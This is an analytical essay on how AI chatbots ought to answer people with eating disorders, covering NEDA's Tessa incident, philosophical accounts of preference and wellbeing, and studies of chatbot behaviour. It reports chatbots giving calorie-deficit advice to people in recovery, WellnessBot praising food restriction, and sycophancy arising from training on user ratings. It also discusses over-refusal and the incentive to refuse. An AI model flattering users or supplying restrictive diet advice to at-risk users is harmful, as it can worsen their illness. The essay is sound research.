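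The advice was moderate, but it caused alarm because it conflicted with eating-disorder treatment. Kendrin Sonneville, the Michigan researcher, told The New York Times that people can't leave an eating disorder behind while trying to lose weight to control their bodies. Treatment teaches patients to trust hunger and fullness again, and counting calories replaces those signals with an external rule. Conason added that gaining weight can be a sign that treatment is working, and that patients often find it very hard to bear. A patient at that stage who asks how to lose weight may not see that she is asking for help undoing her treatment.

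Sonneville's view may not hold for every diagnosis. Some clinicians also help people with binge eating disorder manage their weight, under supervision. But they know their patients, while Tessa's replies were based on only a few sentences, one of which mentioned that a therapist had advised against weight management.

In NEDA's first public reaction, Sarah Chase, its vice president for communications, commented under Maxwell's post that the claim was "a flat out lie". Chase deleted her comments after Maxwell sent screenshots. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that she briefly apologised before deleting them. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May. Chase had told reporters days earlier that Tessa "can't go off script", so she may well have believed what she wrote.

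### How a scripted chatbot came to improvise

Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said the company had upgraded its systems in 2022 and added an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, which composes new sentences instead of choosing prewritten ones.

The design study suggests that this feature answered questions the earlier Tessa could not. Even in the early version, Cass's platform, rather than the researchers' script, recognised users' questions. If Tessa had no answer, it said so and steered the user back to the course. Maxwell's question about losing weight would probably have got this reply in 2020. After the upgrade, a generative model could answer it by recommending a moderate calorie deficit, as ordinary diet writing does.

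Tessa's old script was still in place. Shortly before the scandal, a Gizmodo reporter typed "I hate my body" and "I want to be thin so badly" and got no reply to either (*Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*). Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* (2023) describes the same lack of response. Tessa could therefore fail to reply to a visitor in distress, even though it gave fluent answers to visitors who asked how to lose weight.

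Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, and cite its inappropriate replies in the design study as evidence. That evidence is weak, because a fixed script also produces misplaced praise when a user says something unexpected. They argue more convincingly that nobody can assume a trial's results still hold once the software has changed. The women in the trial used a version that couldn't compose its own advice. By 2023 NEDA was offering a different product to a different group of people, so the trial was little guide to its safety.

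Rauws told The New York Times that the feature had strayed from its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. Tessa received 28,000 messages over that holiday weekend, and 0.1% of those would be 28. How often Tessa gave diet advice to people who asked about losing weight matters more than its failure rate across all messages. Maxwell, Conason and Jamie Drago, who works for a treatment company, all asked about losing weight and got diet advice. Three cases can't establish a rate, especially since people who got safe answers had less reason to post them, but they suggest that Tessa failed on such requests more than once in a thousand times. It isn't publicly known how many earlier users got similar advice. NEDA first said that about 2,500 people had used Tessa before the scandal, and later said more than 5,000.

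### Where the accounts differ

NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA knew of the upgrade. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA wouldn't have approved it. The contract isn't public.

NEDA had earlier warnings that Tessa was sending things its designers hadn't written. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity. They showed Tessa urging her to swap crisps for "healthy" snacks such as fruit. Cass removed the wording. Rauws said it came from a script, not generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. Rauws also described a second incident, in early 2023, in which NEDA itself reported an answer from the generative feature. Thompson said she didn't know what he was referring to. If Rauws is right about the second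 incident, somebody at NEDA had seen generated text months before Maxwell did. Either way, the snack episode was a good reason to start reading the transcripts again.

Accounts also differ on whether Tessa was meant to replace the helpline. NEDA told several reporters that it was not, and Thompson told the Guardian, in *US eating disorder helpline takes down AI chatbot over harmful advice*, that there were business reasons for the closure. But KFF Health News obtained a recording of the March call, in which NEDA's chair told staff that the charity would wind down the helpline "with a transition to Tessa". Thompson emailed volunteers that day about a pivot to AI-assisted technology and named Tessa. Michigan Public reported that she said on 7 June that people may have conflated two separate decisions.

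Fitzsimmons-Craft has consistently said that her team never designed Tessa to do the helpline's job, and nothing in the design study contradicts her. NEDA's leaders seem to have known that the services were different, but they still planned to leave Tessa as the main thing a visitor could talk to. In practice, people who would once have reached a volunteer would reach Tessa instead.

### What became of them

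NEDA closed the helpline anyway. Meisenzahl reported in The American Prospect that NEDA did not rehire the staff and no longer offered support by phone or online chat. Its *Get Help* page now directs people who want to talk to someone to helplines run by other organisations, including the National Alliance for Eating Disorders. The old number appeared in so many resource lists that Anthropic included a note in its instructions to its assistant Claude that the number no longer works.

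A NEDA spokesperson told Upworthy Science that Tessa would return once the charity was confident the chatbot would follow its rules. NEDA's help page lists a screening tool and a treatment finder, but no chatbot. Fitzsimmons-Craft's group has since built a different chatbot with the narrower purpose of encouraging people who screen positive for an eating disorder to seek care. *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues) reports a trial of its components. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates another scripted chatbot, which is in public use in both countries.

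### What Tessa should have been aiming at

Judged by literal compliance, Tessa did fairly well. Maxwell asked for healthy eating tips and got ten. But she also asked about losing weight without triggering her eating disorder. Even a strictly literal answer has to address that requirement, and standard advice for the general public doesn't.

An assistant serving stated preferences would have had to treat that condition as just as important as the wish to lose weight. Conason's case is less clear because she reported her therapist's advice without saying whether she wanted to follow it, and a person can mention such advice in the hope that someone will contradict it. Tessa would at least have had to ask whether she wanted to follow the advice.

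If the target is the user's wellbeing, Tessa should not have recommended the calorie deficit or the calipers in either conversation. It should also respond to someone who writes that she hates her body, so it would still have failed if it had only avoided talking about diets.

NEDA already had a suitable principle for the principle-based target. Thompson said the weight-loss advice went against NEDA's policies and core beliefs. An assistant that followed those policies would have declined to give such advice to anyone, with or without a disclosure. Cass said Tessa had guardrails, but they evidently didn't enforce this policy reliably, and a tester could have found that out by asking a few obvious questions about dieting.

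The operator's purpose is another guide to the right answer, though it is not in any of the four targets. Tessa's operator was NEDA, an eating-disorder charity, and people who open a chat on such a charity's website must be far more likely to be ill than dieters in general. If someone there had sent the bare diet request, with no disclosure, Tessa should have treated it much like the request from a person in recovery.

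Tessa's purpose also meant that refusing diet requests would do little harm, because a healthy person who wanted a diet could find one almost anywhere else. Drago told The Daily Dot that she couldn't understand why nobody had thought to block answers about dieting. Such a block would have been an ordinary safety measure for Tessa, though it would be a bad case of over-refusal in a general assistant.

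An operator's purpose can also justify saying more. A hospital that supervises very-low-calorie diets could reasonably set up an assistant to discuss them in detail with its patients. But an operator's purpose is not enough on its own. Some chatbots on Character.AI were set up as anorexia coaches, and a chatbot that always followed its operator's purpose would have coached users in anorexia.

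## Following the user's stated preferences

A user's stated preferences can conflict. For example, a woman tells her assistant on Monday that she is tired of being ill and wants to eat normally again, then on Friday asks it for an 800-kilocalorie daily plan. An assistant that follows requests literally would write the plan, but one that follows her stated preferences has to consider both messages, and it can't satisfy one without working against the other.

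The assistant brings up recovery only because the user mentioned it, and it doesn't diagnose her or decide what is good for her. Users who resent being lectured about food by a software company have little reason to object, since the assistant is following only their own wishes.

However, the assistant needs memory to do this. Without access to Monday's conversation, it sees only a diet request on Friday. Some users will prefer that, because a remembered disclosure can affect how the assistant answers every later question about lunch.

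### What counts as a preference

"What the user wants" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow. His examples are mostly not about health, but his scheme applies well to the woman who writes on Friday.

| What the assistant follows | Meaning | What she would get on Friday |
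|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Any plan that adds up to 800 kilocalories |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by the instruction | A plan she can actually shop for and cook |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | The plan, if she has been restricting for weeks |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Unclear, for reasons given below |
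| Interests | What is best for her, objectively | Probably more food, and help |
| Values | What the assistant morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | Depends on whose values |

Stated preferences are closest to expressed intentions, but they also include intentions the user voiced on other days. They can differ sharply from revealed preferences, as when a woman says she wants to recover but skips dinner every night.

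Gabriel doubts that any of the first three is a safe guide. People want things that harm them because they lack information, are addicted, care too little about the future or want to hurt themselves. They also scale down their wants to fit their circumstances. Someone who has been ill since she was thirteen may not remember eating without counting calories, and may not think to ask for it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align a system with people's values.

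An assistant could instead follow the user's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. But Gabriel, citing David Hume, points out that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including a self-destructive one. He also considers a stricter idea of rationality, on which some goals are not worth having, but sets it aside because people disagree so much about which goals those are.

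### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a different way to rank a person's desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He thought that having such volitions makes someone a person, and he called a creature without them a "wanton". *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that a wanton does not care about its own will.

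His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire that course notes from Pomona College describe as "not the will that he wants to have".

If the woman who writes on Friday is like him, Frankfurt's account gives the assistant a reason to follow her Monday message, even though a simple rule of following the latest request would discard it. On Monday she said which of her desires she wanted to act on, and Friday's request expresses the desire she hoped to resist.

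### When she wants thinness on reflection

Frankfurt also imagined a willing addict, who is just as dependent but is glad of it, and would try to bring the craving back if it faded. Some people with anorexia are more like him. A woman like this is hungry, so she wants to eat, but she also wants to starve, and on reflection she would rather act on the desire to starve. If an assistant asked about her deeper preference, her answer would match her original request.

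*How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* (Mulkerrin, Bamford and Serpell, 2016) gives some evidence of how common this is. It reports interviews with eight women in outpatient treatment. All eight said their anorexia expressed their principles in some way. Seven also said it sabotaged things they valued, and seven were ambivalent about recovery. So most of them were willing and unwilling addicts at once. The sample is very small, and women who refuse treatment altogether may be less torn.

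Telling the willing woman more facts may not help. They could change her mind if she doesn't know what starvation does to the heart, but many patients already know the risks, some from several hospital admissions.

Looking for a deeper desire doesn't help either, because an illness that can change what a user wants to eat can presumably also change which desires she wants to have. To use her preferences as grounds for supporting recovery, the assistant would have to discount some of them because the illness produced them. Psychiatrists and ethicists have argued for twenty years about whether that is legitimate.

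### Pathological values

Most of the debate has been about refusing treatment. An adult with the capacity (also called competence) to make a medical decision may refuse even lifesaving care. In the United States, doctors assessing capacity usually look for four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning with it, and communicating a choice. The MacCAT-T, a structured interview, tests for these abilities.

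The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, with Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and others, suspected that this test misses something in anorexia. According to *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on their work, they were the first to use the MacCAT-T with these patients, and they added open-ended interviews because their clinical experience made them doubt it would work. The young women they interviewed described difficulties with thinking that a better test of reasoning might detect, but also changes in what mattered to them, which no such test would show.

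Patients said that other parts of life had lost their value and that anorexia had become part of who they were. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, which draws on this research, gives the example of someone for whom being thin is more important than life. Tan and her colleagues called such values pathological, meaning that they come from the disorder. They doubted that refusing food because of such a value would be a competent decision, even if the patient's reasoning was flawless.

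In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of the psychiatrists surveyed agreed that when patients refuse treatment, the anorexia is influencing them and the refusal doesn't fully reflect their true wishes. About 40% thought that patients with mild anorexia could reason properly about treatment, but only 8% thought so of patients with severe anorexia.

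An assistant could use the idea as a filter, considering everything the user says she wants except the wishes that come from anorexia. The two main replies to the idea also apply to the filter.

One reply is that the argument is circular. If an assessor calls a value pathological because the patient has anorexia and the value concerns thinness, nobody with anorexia can show that such a value is really hers. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reviews this criticism and the complaint that assessors don't engage with the patient's reasoning.

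The other objection is about autonomy. Jockeys, ballet dancers and hunger strikers all put something above eating enough, and doctors can't declare them incompetent for that. A defender of Tan can answer that what matters is where a value came from, since the jockey chose racing, while a girl who developed anorexia at fifteen had her priorities changed by an illness. This answer has some force, but people acquire most of their values through causes they didn't choose, such as a religious upbringing or a bereavement, and we don't usually disqualify those values. It is very hard to explain why anorexia is different without saying that it makes people's lives worse. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the girl's wellbeing, and the assistant was supposed to be following her preferences.

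The doctors who see these patients also disagree. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, gave the same written case to specialists in three countries. In Japan, 23% said that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide appropriately, compared with 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States. These specialists gave much more weight to pathological values than those who disagreed. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 women with anorexia, ill for almost nine years on average, in which clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. By that standard, an assistant that assumed every user with anorexia lacked capacity would be wrong about most of them.

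Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, try to keep what is right in Tan's idea without judging anyone's values. They ask whether the patient has values, can access them, can reason with them and can act on the result. They quote a woman, interviewed by Hope and colleagues, who was in hospital and wanted the melon her mother had brought. She had decided to eat it, but her hands shook and she couldn't. Other patients described one part of themselves asking for help and another screaming at them to run.

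This gives the assistant a reason to favour recovery when a user is torn, without calling thinness a bad goal. It gives no such reason for the woman who is at peace with starving, because on this account an unusual value is not evidence of incapacity if she can weigh it and act on it. Harcarik and colleagues also say that assessing capacity takes an extended discussion with the patient, and an assistant may have only two messages to go on.

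### The case of E

In 2012 an English judge, Peter Jackson, had to decide whether doctors could feed a 32-year-old woman with severe anorexia against her stated wishes. The woman, whom the court called E, was intelligent, had once studied medicine, and had eaten no solid food for over a year. Legal scholars still argue over her case and other Court of Protection cases on anorexia. *Severe and Enduring Anorexia Nervosa in the Court of Protection* (Cave and Tan, 2017) examines five of these cases.

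Jackson found that E lacked capacity because her fear of gaining weight was so strong that she couldn't meaningfully weigh the reasons for and against eating. He then ruled that feeding her, by force if necessary, was in her best interests. He called this reasoning a Catch-22, because a person with severe anorexia who decides not to eat is taken, by that decision, to lack the capacity to make it.

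This circular reasoning has persisted in the courts. *How should the law determine capacity to refuse treatment for anorexia?* (2019) accuses one court of it. According to Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024), Nat Davies watched a hearing about a woman called Pam and was surprised by how much trouble the psychiatrists had showing why such an eloquent patient lacked capacity. Davies wondered whether any patient with anorexia could ever pass a capacity test.

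The same post offers the best answer to the charge of circularity. Anorexia heavily affects a person's thinking about food and weight but leaves her thinking about other subjects, such as money, relatively intact, so an assessor can compare how she weighs reasons in the two areas. If she handles a tenancy dispute sensibly but can't give any weight to the risk of her own death when deciding whether to eat, the assessor has evidence of a specific impairment beyond the diagnosis itself. An assistant that has helped a user with both tax forms and meal plans might in principle notice the same difference, but that would be a poor basis for overruling her.

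The stakes are also much lower for an assistant. Jackson was deciding whether doctors could restrain a woman and feed her through a tube. An assistant that declines to write a diet plan does nothing to the user's body, so it needs far less certainty about the user's capacity to refuse the request.

### Requests made in advance

A user who knows that her wishes will change can tell her assistant in advance, "Do not give me calorie counts, even if I ask." Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas as they sailed past the Sirens. Such contracts are the most useful thing that following stated preferences makes possible. An assistant that always followed the latest message would break the contract the first time she asked for a calorie count.

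Harcarik and colleagues describe a patient who is terrified of needles and whose only treatment is an injection. The patient said earlier that they wanted the treatment, but fear overwhelms them when the needle appears. The earlier statement is then better evidence of what the patient values. Similarly, when a user asks for calorie counts at eleven at night, after a dinner that felt too big, what they said earlier may be better evidence of what they value than the request.

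Still, advance requests can't bind forever, because people change their minds for good reasons. Suppose the user develops type 1 diabetes and has to match her insulin to the carbohydrate in her meals. She didn't foresee this when she gave the instruction, and an assistant that refused to discuss the numbers on a food label could put her in danger. Or suppose she has been well for three years and finds the restriction faintly humiliating. In both cases she can give a reason she would have accepted when she made the request, whereas "just this once" is the kind of message she meant the request to guard against.

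One workable rule is to let her decide in advance how the request can end. She might say that it ends two days after she asks to lift it, or when her dietitian agrees. If she hasn't set a condition, the assistant could keep to the request tonight and offer to talk tomorrow about lifting it. If that turns out to be the wrong choice, it does her little harm, because most food packets list the calories anyway. The assistant should never withhold urgent medical information because of an old instruction.

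A user with anorexia might also make an advance request that supports the disorder, such as "When I get weak and say I want to recover, ignore me and keep me fasting." This has the same form as the request about calorie counts, and it also anticipates a change of mind. E similarly signed documents refusing life-prolonging treatment the year before her hearing. Jackson did not uphold them because he wasn't satisfied that she had capacity when she signed. An assistant that went purely by stated preferences would have to honour both kinds of request or neither. Almost everyone would want it to honour only the one about calorie counts, because recovery is better for the user.

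The assistant could perhaps appeal to what a user will think later, but later gratitude is an unreliable standard because the treatment helps to produce it. A skilled pro-anorexia coach might also leave a user grateful. Patients with anorexia sometimes change their minds about compulsory treatment, and some are grateful for it. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women, who generally accepted compulsion when a patient's life was at risk. They cared most about how their parents and clinicians treated them.

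*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines a general form of this problem. It compares several ways for an AI system to serve someone whose preferences change, partly because of the system's influence. Each either rewards the system for steering those preferences or makes it too cautious to be useful.

### Ten days with a recovery chatbot

The closest thing to a trial of such requests is *Private Yet Social*, a South Korean study presented at the CHI conference in 2025. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot called WellnessBot on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave it to 26 women with eating disorders, aged 18 to 38, for ten days. Most had bulimia, and some had diagnosed themselves.

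Before starting, each woman wrote a Wellness Plan with her goals, her warning signs and the coping strategies she wanted to use. WellnessBot checked every message against the plan. One woman had listed stopping at the grocery store on the way home as a warning sign. When she told WellnessBot that she had binged and purged and was now out walking, it reminded her not to go into the store. She walked for an hour or two, avoided the store and went home. Her plan had worked as an advance request for that reminder.

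The researchers didn't accept every plan, however. They asked one participant to change her goal of losing weight, and she removed it. Another wanted to live healthily on small portions without bingeing or purging, and she dropped the small portions after a similar request. These requests are hard to fault, but in making them the researchers were no longer following stated preferences. They had decided before the study began which preferences the chatbot could serve, and users of a finished product would never see that decision.

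Of the 25 women who answered, 20 rated WellnessBot helpful or very helpful for their recovery, and 22 wanted to go on using such chatbots. They valued being able to talk without being judged or having to look after the listener's feelings. Twelve thought of it as a friend. One woman with anorexia followed its suggestion to talk to her husband, who offered to help and looked into hospitals. Another said she had not originally intended to stop bingeing and vomiting, but the conversations made her see what it was doing to her relationships. Her case is awkward for an assistant meant to follow users' stated preferences, because the chatbot helped her by changing what she wanted.

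In the chat logs, WellnessBot congratulated one user on losing weight and told her to keep adjusting her diet. It reassured another that everything she had eaten that morning was nutritious except the cookie. When a woman with anorexia wrote that she had wanted more snacks but stopped herself, it told her she had done a great job holding back. That reply supported her immediate wish to eat less, although her plan was about recovery.

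None of the 26 participants noticed anything wrong, even though the researchers had warned them to expect harmful advice. Many trusted the chatbot because they assumed it had learned from reliable data. After the ten days, they felt more confident in their treatment and less concerned about their illness. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether WellnessBot caused these changes, and feeling less concerned isn't necessarily good for someone with anorexia.

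### What user ratings reward

If users can't tell harmful praise from support, then training on their ratings will teach a model to give more of it. From people's choices between pairs of replies, developers fit a score for each reply so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If people pick the agreeable reply over the frank one 60% of the time, the agreeable reply gets a score about 0.41 higher. Developers then train the model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty of strength β for drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, a common choice, a model that began with even odds ends up choosing the agreeable reply about 58 times for each frank one, or about 98% of the time.

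Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On posts where members of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. On statements about harmful acts, including self-harm, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, which seems to mean percentage points, since it matches the average gap across the study's three sets of messages.

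The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a version that took their side, and the rest got one that didn't. Those with the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair.

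None of the participants were discussing food, and the sample was American. The experiments also compared agreement with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so part of the gap may reflect how much people dislike disapproval. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, but they infer that such training has probably already made models more sycophantic. That seems very likely given how the method works.

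A rating also records only one moment. The woman would probably have given the 800-kilocalorie plan a thumbs up on Friday night, and that rating would not have reflected what she wanted when she wrote on Monday. So a company that tries to follow users' stated preferences by training on their ratings will tend to build an assistant that follows their latest request. Cheng and colleagues want developers to train for longer-term outcomes than immediate satisfaction. A simple start would be to ask users a week later whether they were glad of the answer, though a user who has relapsed by then may say yes.

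### The four test requests

When a user asks for a diet plan and gives no other details, he has stated one preference and nothing that conflicts with it. The assistant might ask what the plan is for so it can help him better. If he says he'd rather not explain, it would write the plan.

After the user's disclosure, only the diet request clearly calls for a different answer. A severely restrictive plan would work against her recovery, so the assistant should tell her that and decline to write it for now. It could offer to help with a meal that fits her recovery. It can do this without claiming to know better than she does, because it is reminding her of her own goal. Telling her that this is "the anorexia talking" would be unwise. Some patients find it helpful to think of the illness as separate from themselves, but others feel that people then blame everything they say on it.

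But this answer is weak because it depends on her expressing a wish to recover. "I'm recovering from anorexia" implies that wish, but she might say only "I have anorexia", which doesn't. And if she replies that she has thought about it for weeks and no longer wants to recover, her stated preferences stop conflicting. The assistant could wait a day or ask her again, but after that, if it follows only her preferences, it has to write the plan.

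In the purging request, the user wants to purge without anyone noticing. These stated preferences are compatible, so an assistant that followed them would help, unless the user had earlier said that they wanted to stop.

The pro-ana request raises a worse problem, because here Frankfurt's distinction supports fasting over recovery. The user wants messages to keep them fasting, presumably because they are hungry and don't want to act on it. That is a second-order volition. Judging by this request alone, the user's deeper preference is to starve, so an assistant that followed people's deeper preferences would write the messages.

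## Aiming at the user's wellbeing

An assistant that aimed at the user's wellbeing would choose the answer that leaves her better off, and would give weight to her wishes only as far as satisfying them is good for her. It would therefore refuse to write messages meant to keep her fasting, even if she had thought it over and still wanted them.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer at least one mode trained for long-term wellbeing instead of the user's approval of the next reply. They point out that people trust mentors and therapists partly because these advisers will say unwelcome things. They define wellbeing roughly as how far a conversation supports a person's life over the following weeks and years, without committing to a philosophical theory. This definition is precise enough for most advice, but in anorexia the choice of theory can change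 what to advise.

### What makes someone better off

Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into three kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

Hedonists hold that a person's wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the assistant's answer depends on the period over which it adds them up. Losing weight can feel very good to someone with anorexia. *A perfect storm* quotes a patient who said that being thin gave her a "sense of pride, power, and accomplishment". Starving can also relieve the anxiety that food arouses, and *Compulsivity in anorexia nervosa* describes a theory that people eventually become proud of dieting itself, whether or not they lose more weight. An assistant that considered only how the user felt tonight would probably write the diet plan they asked for. Over a lifetime, low mood, illness and the risk of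 an early death should far outweigh the pride.

According to desire theories, people are better off when they get what they want. The simplest version counts only current desires. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a boy who, furious that his mother has banned him from a nightclub, holds a gun to his own head and wants to fire. Nobody thinks that firing would make his life go better, so many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This has the same problem as informed preferences, because a well-informed woman could still value thinness above everything else, and an assistant following the theory would again write her plan.

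According to objective list theories, some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. These theories give the assistant its clearest reason to refuse, though critics say it is elitist to tell people what is good for them. If the list also includes autonomy, overriding someone's choice always takes away something that is good for her, even when doing so is worth it.

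What an assistant counts as part of wellbeing also affects its everyday answers. An assistant that considered only physical health, and took its idea of health from ordinary diet advice, might tell a woman recovering from an eating disorder to skip the cake at a friend's birthday. If it also counted friendship, it would probably tell her to go and eat the cake.

Recovery is better for nearly everyone with anorexia, whether wellbeing is measured by lifetime pleasure or by an objective list of goods. The hardest exceptions are people who have been ill for decades despite many treatments. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* (Yan, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found a few papers suggesting that a small minority of such patients may be entitled to refuse even life-saving treatment because of their quality of life. An assistant could reasonably stop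 urging such a patient to accept treatment, but that wouldn't give it a reason to help her starve.

### Fifteen experts on what does harm

Aiming at the user's wellbeing also requires knowing which answers make people with eating disorders worse. The most detailed attempt to find out is Winecoff and Klyman's *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025). They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates for 30 to 60 minutes each. The group included Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped develop Tessa, and Sharon Maxwell, whose screenshots led NEDA to withdraw it. Winecoff and Klyman asked the experts what they knew about patients' use of AI and which kinds of exchange they considered risky. When an expert knew little about AI, the interviewers explained it or discussed social media instead.

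Winecoff and Klyman used abductive analysis, in which researchers start from something existing theories explain badly and look for a better explanation. Their puzzle was that AI safety tests mostly check for answers that openly promote eating disorders, while clinicians describe subtle influences that build up slowly. An early industry benchmark from MLCommons explicitly left out dieting advice and negative body image, although both are well-documented risk factors.

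Winecoff labelled passages in the transcripts. Some labels, such as "distorted body image", came from earlier research, and others, such as "co-rumination" (dwelling on bad feelings together), came from the interviews. After discussing the labels with Klyman, she went through the transcripts again and grouped related labels into themes. The experts then checked their quotations and commented on the interpretation. The analysis produced seven categories of harm.

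| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Generalised diet and health advice | Giving a standard weight-loss plan to someone whose health is unknown |
| Encouraging disordered behaviours | Recommending a dangerously fast way to lose weight |
| Supporting concealment of symptoms | Helping a user hide restriction from their family |
| Creating "thinspiration" | Writing an idealised "what I eat in a day" for a very thin celebrity |
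| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | Rating how attractive a user is |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | Suggesting a relaxation exercise that dwells on the stomach |
| Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders | Implying that only thin, white young women get them |

A filter that blocked every dangerous method would catch much of the material on disordered behaviours and concealment, but very little of the other harmful material. Brittany Matheson, a Stanford psychologist, had to warn a team building a relaxation tool not to direct patients' attention to their stomachs or thighs, because this could set off the preoccupations they were being treated for. The exercise contained no dangerous method and would have been harmless to most people.

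Agreeing with a user can also do harm. If a young person talks at length about hating herself and the assistant matches her mood, each reply may look kind, and the harm may appear only over many exchanges. Richard Lopez, a psychologist, thought that an AI tool should stop working at that point. That seems too drastic, since its silence could easily make her feel worse, and the assistant can be sympathetic without agreeing with her.

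Correct advice can also be wrong for a particular person. Matheson gave the example of a doughnut for breakfast, which may be a poor choice for someone with diabetes but the healthiest one available to someone with anorexia. Another expert explained that people with anorexia may treat information about a "normal" diet as rules. Clinicians therefore often avoid answering the literal question. If a patient asks why she needs so many calories, Savannah Erwin, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, would rather respond to the patient's uncertainty about feeding herself than debate the number.

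These categories describe plausible harms, not measured effects. Winecoff and Klyman found their first interviewees through their own contacts, interviewed experts rather than patients, and didn't test how often AI systems do any of these things. The first category is also so broad that it includes calorie estimates that many people use without trouble. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful.

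### When a plan does more harm than good

Suppose that an assistant can either write a detailed restrictive plan or decline. Let p be the chance that the user is at risk, H the harm of the plan to an at-risk user, and B its benefit to anyone else. If declining counts as zero, the expected value of writing the plan is

(1 − p) × B − p × H.

This is positive when (1 − p) × B is larger than p × H. Adding p × B to both sides gives B > p × (B + H), so writing the plan is better only if

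p < B / (B + H).

If the plan does 1 unit of good for each person who isn't at risk (B = 1) and 10 units of harm to each person who is (H = 10), the assistant should decline when more than 1/11, or about 9%, of the people asking are at risk. If 1,000 people send the same request and 50 are at risk, the plan does 950 units of good and 500 of harm, so the assistant should write it. If 200 are at risk, it does 800 units of good and 2,000 of harm, so the assistant should decline.

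Doctors face the same problem when they don't know whether a patient has a disease. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, give the standard rule, which is to treat when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 10%. For an assistant, declining a request corresponds to treating a patient. The benefit of declining is the harm H that at-risk users avoid, and the harm is the benefit B that everyone else loses. Under the same rule, the assistant should decline when the probability that the user is at risk is above 1 / (1 + H/B), which equals B / (B + H).

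Djulbegovic and colleagues also surveyed 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, and found that fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, but a model that included intuition and regret predicted their choices better than a calculation of benefit and harm alone. Regret may influence an AI company's choices in a similar way. A harmful diet plan can end up in the news, while a healthy dieter who is refused just leaves, so the company has a reason to refuse more often than its users' wellbeing requires.

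Nobody has measured B or H for diet plans, and the values 1 and 10 are only illustrative. For an 800-kilocalorie plan, B is probably much smaller than 1, because a healthy person gains little from such a diet unsupervised, and a patient on a supervised diet should already have a plan from the clinic. If B is 0.1, the threshold falls to about 1%. If the unsupervised diet is bad for healthy users as well, B is negative and the assistant should decline however small p is. The best wellbeing argument against writing this plan may therefore be how little good it does anyone, rather than how likely the user is to be ill.

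An ordinary meal plan for gradual weight loss helps more people and does less harm to those at risk. If B is 1 and H is 3, the threshold is 25%. By the earlier estimate, at most about a tenth of people trying to lose weight ever have an eating disorder, which is below that threshold. An assistant should therefore usually help with such a plan unless something in the conversation suggests a higher risk.

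### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p and H as independent, but they probably rise together. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes medical decisions in which the probability of disease is independent of the value of the outcomes from those in which it isn't. When a message shows several signs of an eating disorder, the user is more likely to be ill and more likely to be severely ill, so a fixed H would make the assistant too lenient with the people in most danger.

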